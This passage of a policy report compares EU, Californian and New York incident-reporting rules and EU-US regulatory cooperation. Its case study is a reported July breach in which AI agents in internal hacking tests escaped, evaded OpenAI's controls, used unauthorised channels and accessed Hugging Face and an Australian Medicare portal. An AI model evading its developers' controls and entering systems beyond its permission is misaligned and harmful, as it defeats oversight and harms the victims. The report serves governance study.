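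California's deadlines in the table come from a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and New York's come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

| Rules | Incident | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
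| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days | Same |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
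| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

If the reporting periods began on 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July to report under the Code's rule on cybersecurity breaches and until 4 August in California. New York's law would have given it until 23 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before any of these dates, so a common deadline would not have produced an earlier warning.

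The deadline's starting point could matter more. New York's 72 hours begin once a company has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. OpenAI had seen signs of escaping models weeks earlier, and a regulator could ask whether the 72 hours should have begun then. They would have begun then only if the earlier escapes were themselves reportable incidents.

### Whether the European duty applied

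The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model's release, except for tests in real-world conditions. How much this exemption helps OpenAI depends on which models were involved, and the company's description of them changed. In July, in a statement quoted by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, it named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already launched, and "an even more capable pre-release model". In August it attributed the incident mainly to an "internal-only research model". The August description is legally better for OpenAI because a model the company never plans to sell might never be subject to the act's duties.

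The Commission thinks the act can apply anyway. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that four members of the European Parliament disagree. They say the act does not cover testing, and they want to close the gap. One of them, Brando Benifei, was one of the act's main architects.

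A court might well side with Benifei, because a model that escapes from a test has not gone on sale. The exception for real-world tests is also hard to apply here, because the act defines them as trials of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended this attack. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers can lose the exemption by publishing their work on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not publish the research model.

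GPT-5.6 Sol gives the Commission a better argument, since the exemption ends when a model reaches the market. OpenAI could reply that the version with reduced safeguards was a separate test model. The Commission would also have to show an effect in the EU, and the victim was American. When OpenAI announced its role, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data from Hugging Face's customers or partners.

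If the rules did apply, the breach would fall under the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day deadline. OpenAI has signed the Code, but Meta has not. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) names Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents. For an identical breach by a Meta model, the Commission would have to rely on the act's own definition and argue, for instance, that the hack seriously harmed property.

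### Whether the Californian duty applied

California's law has no exemption for testing, and it requires developers to state in an incident report whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It therefore covers an unreleased OpenAI model if training took more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI has not published the research model's training compute. It describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it has not published that model's training compute either.

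Harm is a bigger obstacle, because there are no reports that the breach injured anyone or caused anything close to the $1 billion in damage that could qualify as a catastrophe. The remaining category is deception. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels and evaded OpenAI's controls. Since the tests were meant to measure hacking skill, OpenAI could hardly claim that it had designed them to provoke an escape. But an official would still have to decide whether the agents had deceived the company or merely exploited weak security, and whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. The Institute for Law & AI found it "far from clear" whether the laws of California, New York or Illinois required a report.

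The European rules covered this kind of harm but perhaps not the model. California's rules applied to unreleased models, though the breach may not have caused a kind of harm they covered. Reports to California are confidential, so OpenAI may have filed one without the public knowing.

### What the authorities did

In late August the European Commission sent its first information requests to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak. It also called the AI Act's scientific panel to a special meeting on losses of control and on how well people can monitor new models. On 9 October Virkkunen told the panel that the security questions in the requests included whether companies keep models in environments the models cannot break out of, Constantin reports. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU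 was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks.

According to a report that Uuk summarises, in November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

In September, US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. That month, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the AI industry. That investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach probably did not prompt it.

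There is no public sign that the AI Office and an American authority exchanged information about the breach, though they may have done so privately. All the available evidence suggests that the Commission's early information came from the companies. Virkkunen said in November that such incidents are often international and likely to happen again. But a warning about an attack would move slowly through the forums where the EU is seeking global rules, such as the G7.

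Police can cooperate faster through the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the United States and most EU countries have joined. Its members must keep a contact point available day and night, and investigators could use it regardless of how much compute went into a model. But police look for crimes, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Police may have little interest in a case with no criminal, even if it matters a great deal to AI regulators.

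### The Australian portal

Australia's government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had gained access to one of its online portals. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the portal was connected with Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A common EU-US threshold would not have helped, because the European and Californian reporting rules do not require a developer to tell a foreign government that its model has entered that government's systems. California's 24-hour rule might require disclosure to a foreign agency "with jurisdiction", but only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Australia needed either a duty to warn the victim or a foreign authority that knew about the access and was free to share the information.

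### Which difference mattered

One way to compare the four differences is to suppose that the EU and California had removed only one of them before July.

| Change | Likely effect in this case |
|---|---|
| One compute threshold | None in the EU if it adopted 10^26 and the models exceeded it. At 10^25, California might cover more models, but its harm test would still be in doubt |
| One definition of an incident, including serious hacks | California would probably have had a right to a report |
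| One rule covering unreleased models | The Commission would have had a clearer right to a report |
| A legal channel between authorities | Each could have passed on what it knew |

The compute threshold mattered least. GPT-4 had already exceeded 10^25 operations in 2023, so the models in the breach almost certainly did too. Whether they exceeded 10^26 is unknown, but knowing would not have settled the main legal questions.

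California's main weakness was its narrow definition of an incident, and the Commission's was doubt about how its rules applied to unreleased models. The Commission still learned of the breach because OpenAI told it. The lack of a channel between authorities mattered more for cooperation. The Commission had information by 21 July, but confidentiality rules left it no clear way to share any unpublished details with an American regulator.

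The lack of shared terms probably did little harm this time, since OpenAI is American, could brief US officials itself and announced its role the same day. Both definitions would matter much more with a less open company. The Commission might have had nothing to share if OpenAI had relied on the testing exemption and said nothing.

### A shared incident form

A shared reporting form like the one described earlier could also cover incidents. It could include the details companies are already expected to report under the Code of Practice and California's law, such as the dates, the model and a plain description of events, plus a few others. Much of the form could have been filled in for the Hugging Face breach from what OpenAI later published.

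| Entry | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Dates of the incident and of its discovery | 11 to 13 July; 20 July |
| Models and versions | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model; exact versions not public |
| Release status | One launched, one internal |
| Training compute, by stage | Not public |
| Setting and active safeguards | Internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards |
| Organisations affected | Hugging Face, OpenAI and others |
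| Countries affected | Not fully public |
| Harm, known and suspected | Compromised systems; possible loss of data |
| Response so far | Investigation with outside experts |
| Authorities and victims already informed | The Commission, before publication; other recipients not fully public |
| Legal category under each law | Disputed |
| Who may receive each entry | Unknown |

Compute is one of the twelve entries. The list of affected countries would have been more useful, since in November the Commission was still asking about effects in the EU. An entry on who had been told might have shown the gap in Australia months earlier, if OpenAI already knew about the portal. In the last entry, on confidentiality, a developer could agree at the start to let the AI Office and CAISI exchange the basic facts, while withholding technical details that might help another attacker.

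A developer cannot know everything within five days, so it would need to update the form after filing it. The Code already asks companies to update a report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks. The form could build on an existing EU template. *AI Act, consultazione UE sugli incidenti gravi dei sistemi a rischio* (Caimmi, 2025) reports that the Commission drafted one in 2025 for serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, and that it wanted its approach to be consistent with the OECD's common reporting framework. But that template was written for systems classified by use, such as hiring or medicine, and would need extra entries for a model that escapes during a test.

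California's Office of Emergency Services runs its own reporting mechanism and could offer the form for voluntary use without new legislation. New York's regulator can make rules, so it may be able to make parts of the form compulsory. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would override the incident-reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois. A federal reporting duty could give the AI Office one American counterpart instead of three. The post also warns that the bill would still override the state laws if a court struck down the bill's own transparency requirements, which could leave American authorities with fewer reports to share.

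## What EU-US cooperation in other industries shows about shared definitions

European and American authorities already exchange confidential files and rely on each other's inspections in several older industries. The arrangements for medicines, competition law, derivatives clearing houses, personal data and aviation can help to test the three views. For each, it matters whether the two sides shared definitions, how they protected confidential information, whether their authorities had matching powers, and what they achieved.

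### Two kinds of mutual recognition

In the more ambitious kind of mutual recognition, a country accepts a foreign product because it meets the rules of the country where it was made. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, found only two examples, one among EU members and one between Australia and New Zealand. According to a presentation published by the European Parliament, this kind of recognition was not an option in the transatlantic trade talks of the 2010s because the EU and the US had neither free movement nor a common supreme court.

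In the other kind, the importing country keeps its own rules but lets a competent foreign body check that a product meets them. By 2016 the world had more than 130 mutual recognition agreements, most of them of this kind. Under such an agreement for frontier AI, CAISI would test a model against the AI Act's requirements and the AI Office would accept the result. Neither side would have to change its compute threshold.

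### Medicine factories: the failure of 1998

The EU and the United States both inspect medicine factories to check that they follow "good manufacturing practice". In 1998 they agreed to accept each other's inspections, as one of six parts of a trade agreement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three years to decide whether the inspection systems of the EU's 15 member states were equivalent to its own.

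The US and the EU defined good manufacturing practice differently. The FDA meant the legal requirements for making a drug, while the EU meant the part of quality assurance that keeps products consistent. GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report by US congressional auditors, explains that they agreed the text would include both definitions and attribute one to each side. FDA officials did not consider an identical definition essential, because they were assessing whether the inspection systems were equivalent.

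That assessment was the harder problem. The agreement listed about 30 criteria, but eight months after it took effect the FDA had not worked out how to apply them or which features of its own system the Europeans had to match. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objected that the idea of equivalence allowed "imprecise, subjective comparisons". The two sides were also still discussing how to protect confidential documents. The FDA expected to spend about $10 million and 125 staff-years on the work through the first operational year.

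After several inspections, the FDA offered to recognise only some member states, according to *End of TTIP?*, an article for the pharmaceutical industry. The EU refused, and the arrangement never took effect.

Most of the wider trade agreement failed too. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that only two of its six parts still worked, covering a fifth of the expected trade. In an earlier study, *Transatlantic MRAs*, Pelkmans and de Brito (2015) concluded that if the two sides' rules start too far apart, the conditions for recognition become so strict that they defeat its purpose. This supports setting common standards first. But they also found that domestic regulators must be convinced that an agreement will not weaken protection, and a shared definition alone cannot convince them.

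### The revival of 2017

Both sides still had a practical reason to share inspections. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reported in *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017) that about 80 per cent of the manufacturers of active ingredients for medicines available in the EU were outside the EU. If European and American inspectors stopped checking the same factories, they would have more time for riskier ones elsewhere.

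The new text, *Decision No 1/2017* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2017), has a single definition of good manufacturing practice, which the first version lacked. Elsewhere it is more like a mapping between the two systems. The EU recognises an "equivalent" authority and the United States a "capable" one, and the text groups both under the term "recognized authority". An appendix lists each side's applicable laws. Under the text, equivalence does not require identical procedures.

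Seven criteria replaced the earlier 30 or so. To qualify, an authority must:

- have the legal power to inspect factories against a standard of good manufacturing practice;
- manage conflicts of interest ethically;
- be able to evaluate and reduce risks;
- oversee the factories in its territory;
- have sufficient resources and use them;
- employ trained and qualified inspectors;
- have the tools to protect the public from poor-quality medicines.

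As well as reviewing paperwork, the FDA sent experts to Europe from 2014 to watch EU officials audit each of the 28 national inspectorates, according to *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019). The FDA also made confidentiality commitments with every regulator.

Congress had to change the law to make those commitments useful. American inspection reports were often so heavily redacted that foreign regulators could do little with them. The National Academies' expert panel report, *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020), explains that a new provision of US law allowed a "super confidentiality commitment", under which the EU could receive fuller reports. Even then, the panel wanted companies to agree to let regulators share unredacted reports, according to Pharmaceutical Technology (2019), a trade magazine.

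The FDA recognised the European authorities in stages, which avoided the dispute that had ended the first attempt. It approved the last one, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019, four days before the arrangement was due to end automatically if the assessments were incomplete. Recognition can also be partial. For human medicines, the agency accepts Slovak inspections only for certain chemically made ingredients of drugs taken by mouth, according to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*.

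When one side asks for an inspection report, the other must send it within 30 days. Accepting a report means relying on its facts, so each authority still decides for itself what to do about a bad factory. An authority may also reject a report if it gives reasons, or send its own inspectors in exceptional cases.

By December 2019, the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. The Europeans had carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 at theirs. These figures show that the authorities saved work, but they don't show whether medicines became safer. According to Abdoo, the National Academies panel found a surprising lack of data on how well such agreements work anywhere.

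The arrangement has since expanded. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) reports that the FDA finished assessing the EU's authorities for veterinary medicines in May 2026, and that European authorities have been able to rely on FDA inspections in other countries since October 2025. It still does not cover human vaccines. The arrangement also survived a change of president. The US trade representative signed it on 19 January 2017, the day before Trump first took office, and the FDA completed most of the work during his first term.

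The agreement also gives some support to the idea of regulating companies rather than models. The two sides recognise each other's inspections of how manufacturers operate, but each still decides which medicines to approve.

### Competition: cooperation under different laws

EU and US competition authorities began cooperating without first agreeing on common standards. In September 1991 the European Commission and the US government agreed to notify each other of cases that affected the other's interests, exchange information and coordinate their investigations. The Court of Justice ruled in 1994 that the Commission had lacked the power to conclude the agreement alone, so the Council and the Commission approved it together in 1995.

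The EU and the US use different thresholds for merger notification, based on the companies' turnover in the EU and mainly on the value of the deal in the US. One authority may therefore be notified of a merger when the other is not, as with an AI model whose training compute falls between the two thresholds. The legal tests also differed. Until 2004, the EU test was whether a merger would create or strengthen a dominant position, while the US test was whether it might substantially lessen competition.

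The 1991 agreement left both sides' secrecy laws in place. Officials can discuss timetables and their general analysis of a case, but they usually need a company's consent, called a waiver, before they exchange its documents. Merging companies often agree because they want quick decisions and compatible remedies, while members of a secret cartel have much less reason to help.

Waivers have helped EU and US competition authorities reach matching outcomes. In July 1994 Microsoft let the Commission and the US Justice Department share its information, and the two authorities negotiated matching settlements over its software licences. In 1998 both made WorldCom's takeover of the telephone company MCI conditional on the sale of MCI's internet business, which sold for $1.75 billion.

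Authorities that cooperated could still reach different decisions. In 2001 the Justice Department accepted General Electric's purchase of Honeywell with conditions, but the Commission blocked it, although the two had been in contact throughout. They disagreed about whether a company that sold both aircraft engines and cockpit electronics would harm its competitors and, eventually, its customers. In 2002 they published joint guidance on coordinating merger cases.

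EU and US concepts in competition law gradually became more alike after the two sides began cooperating. In 1997 the Commission adopted a method of defining markets that resembled the American one, and in 2004 the EU moved its merger test closer to the American test.

The case fits the sceptics' view well, since authorities on both sides could investigate a merger and try to stop it, although the American ones had to go to court. But it weakens the claim that cooperation needs a law on sharing secrets, because companies' consent was often enough. A developer's waiver could similarly let CAISI and the AI Office exchange routine test reports.

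### Clearing houses: two numbers with different counting rules

A derivatives clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a financial contract and pays if one of them defaults. It protects itself by collecting collateral, known as margin. International standards published in 2012 gave regulators a common basis, but the EU and the United States still required different amounts of margin. For contracts traded on exchanges, EU rules required enough to cover two days of price changes, while US rules required enough to cover one day.

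American clearing houses collected margin for one day's risk, compared with two in Europe, but their counting rule was stricter. They collected margin on every customer's position, whereas European clearing houses could first offset customers' positions against each other. Suppose one customer has bought 100 contracts and another has sold 80. If one day's risk on a contract requires $1,000 of margin, the American method requires 180 × $1,000, or $180,000. The European method leaves 20 contracts after offsetting, so even at about $1,400 each for two days' risk, it requires only $28,000.

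In February 2016, after about three years of talks, the European Commission and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission announced a common approach. The EU would accept the one-day rule for customers, but American clearing houses seeking recognition had to use two days for their members' own positions. European and American regulators also signed an arrangement to exchange information, and in June the EU's markets authority recognised the clearing house of CME, the large Chicago exchange.

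This dispute resembles the one over 10^25 and 10^26 operations because comparing the two numbers was misleading without the counting rules. The regulators compared the protection that each system gave instead of adopting a single number for every case. They could do this because a clearing house can calculate its margin precisely, whereas nobody can calculate how much protection a compute threshold gives.

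### Personal data: shared principles that did not last

EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. In 2000 the Commission accepted Safe Harbour, an arrangement under which American companies promised to follow a common list of privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that broke their promises. More than 4,000 companies had joined by October 2015, when the Court of Justice struck down the Commission's decision.

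The court's main concerns were that US intelligence agencies could access the data and that Europeans lacked legal remedies. The EU and US agreed on a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. The court struck that down too in July 2020, for similar reasons.

A third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, has been in force since July 2023. It depends on an order by President Biden that limits US surveillance and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints. The EU's General Court upheld the arrangement in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. A president could still revoke the order.

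Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield had shared written principles and an American regulator to enforce them against companies, but the principles did not bind American intelligence agencies. An agreement on AI files could have the same weakness. If CAISI promised to keep the AI Office's documents secret but another American agency could demand them, the Commission might be unable to treat the promise as adequate protection.

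### Aviation safety

The EU and the United States signed an aviation safety agreement in 2008, and it took effect in May 2011. It lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rely on much of each other's work when they certify aircraft and parts. The agreement protects confidential information, subject to each side's laws. The two agencies have similar powers, and their technical standards for large aircraft are mostly the same after decades of joint work.

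The two regulators' trust in each other still has limits. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA approved it the same month. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. EASA suspended flights in Europe a day before the FAA grounded the aircraft. EASA then carried out its own review and let the plane return in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA did. It could check the American conclusions because it had its own powers and expertise.

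### The five cases compared

| Case | Shared definitions | Confidentiality | Matching powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, 1998 | Two definitions of good manufacturing practice | Still under discussion in 1999 | Both could inspect, but the FDA doubted some authorities | Never fully in operation |
| Medicines, since 2017 | One main definition, with some separate terms | Commitments with each regulator; new US legal power | Yes, after assessment | 157 FDA inspections put off by December 2019 |
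| Competition, since 1991 | No | Company waivers | Largely | Coordinated merger decisions and settlements, with some conflicts |
| Clearing houses, 2016 | Partly, through international standards | Arrangement between regulators | Yes | Recognition of CME's clearing house |
| Personal data, since 2000 | Yes, for companies | Promises by companies; surveillance a problem | Only partly | Two arrangements struck down, a third in force |
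| Aviation, since 2011 | Largely | Clause in the agreement | Yes | Reliance on each other's certification work |

In every successful case, both sides had authorities that could investigate and act. Shared definitions are a poorer guide to success, since competition authorities cooperated without them and two data arrangements failed despite having them. The need for shared definitions also depends on the kind of cooperation. Competition authorities exchange information but reach their own decisions, so they need few common terms. Medicine and aviation regulators rely on each other's findings, so they need standards similar enough for a foreign report to cover what they need to know.

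Five cases, chosen partly because they are well documented, cannot establish a general rule, and other cases might support a different conclusion. Correia de Brito and colleagues mention an EU-US agreement on marine equipment that began with aligned international rules, which supports the case for common standards. The two medicines agreements make the best comparison because they involved the same industry and the same authorities. But the second combined a common definition with new confidentiality rules, years of observed audits and gradual recognition, so nobody can tell how much the definition contributed.

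The medicines criteria can also show how far AI authorities are from mutual recognition. The AI Office would meet the requirements for legal powers, but perhaps not the requirement for sufficient resources. CAISI and California's attorney general would lack the required legal powers, because neither can require tests of a model.

### How far AI testing resembles aviation safety

On 17 June 2026, five days after the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, Ursula von der Leyen spoke to G7 leaders and technology executives in Evian, France. "We test planes before flying them," she said, according to Channel NewsAsia's *In US, EU mutual interest for Europe to use best AI models*. She added that the EU and the United States led the world in aviation safety and could "show the way" in AI too.

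The comparison supports the case for testing before release. The FAA and EASA also still work together. The day after her speech, they promised to exchange more information on safety oversight and bring their approval processes for new technology closer together, according to the FAA (2026). They still had this work to do 15 years after their agreement took effect, which suggests how long AI authorities might need.

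Aviation has settled test methods. European and American rules both require the maker of a large passenger aircraft to show that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked, so an official on either side knows what a pass means. AI testers have no agreed test of a model's ability to attack computer networks. An aircraft's design is also relatively stable, and the manufacturer needs approval for important changes, whereas an AI company can update a model within weeks.

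An airliner cannot enter service without a certificate, and both the FAA and EASA can issue one. Neither the AI Office nor CAISI certifies frontier models before release, so neither issues an approval that the other could recognise.

The industry is also more evenly balanced between the EU and the US in aviation than in frontier AI. Boeing wants to sell in Europe and Airbus in the United States, so each side has companies that would suffer if cooperation broke down. Most frontier AI developers are American, and the United States needs European approval for their models much less than Europe needs access to them.

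Security is another difference between aviation and AI. Evidence that an aircraft wing is weak is commercially sensitive, but it gives few people a new way to cause harm. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills might help an attacker. Even with an agreed pass mark, CAISI might therefore be able to tell the AI Office only whether a model had passed, whereas an aviation regulator would expect to see the evidence.
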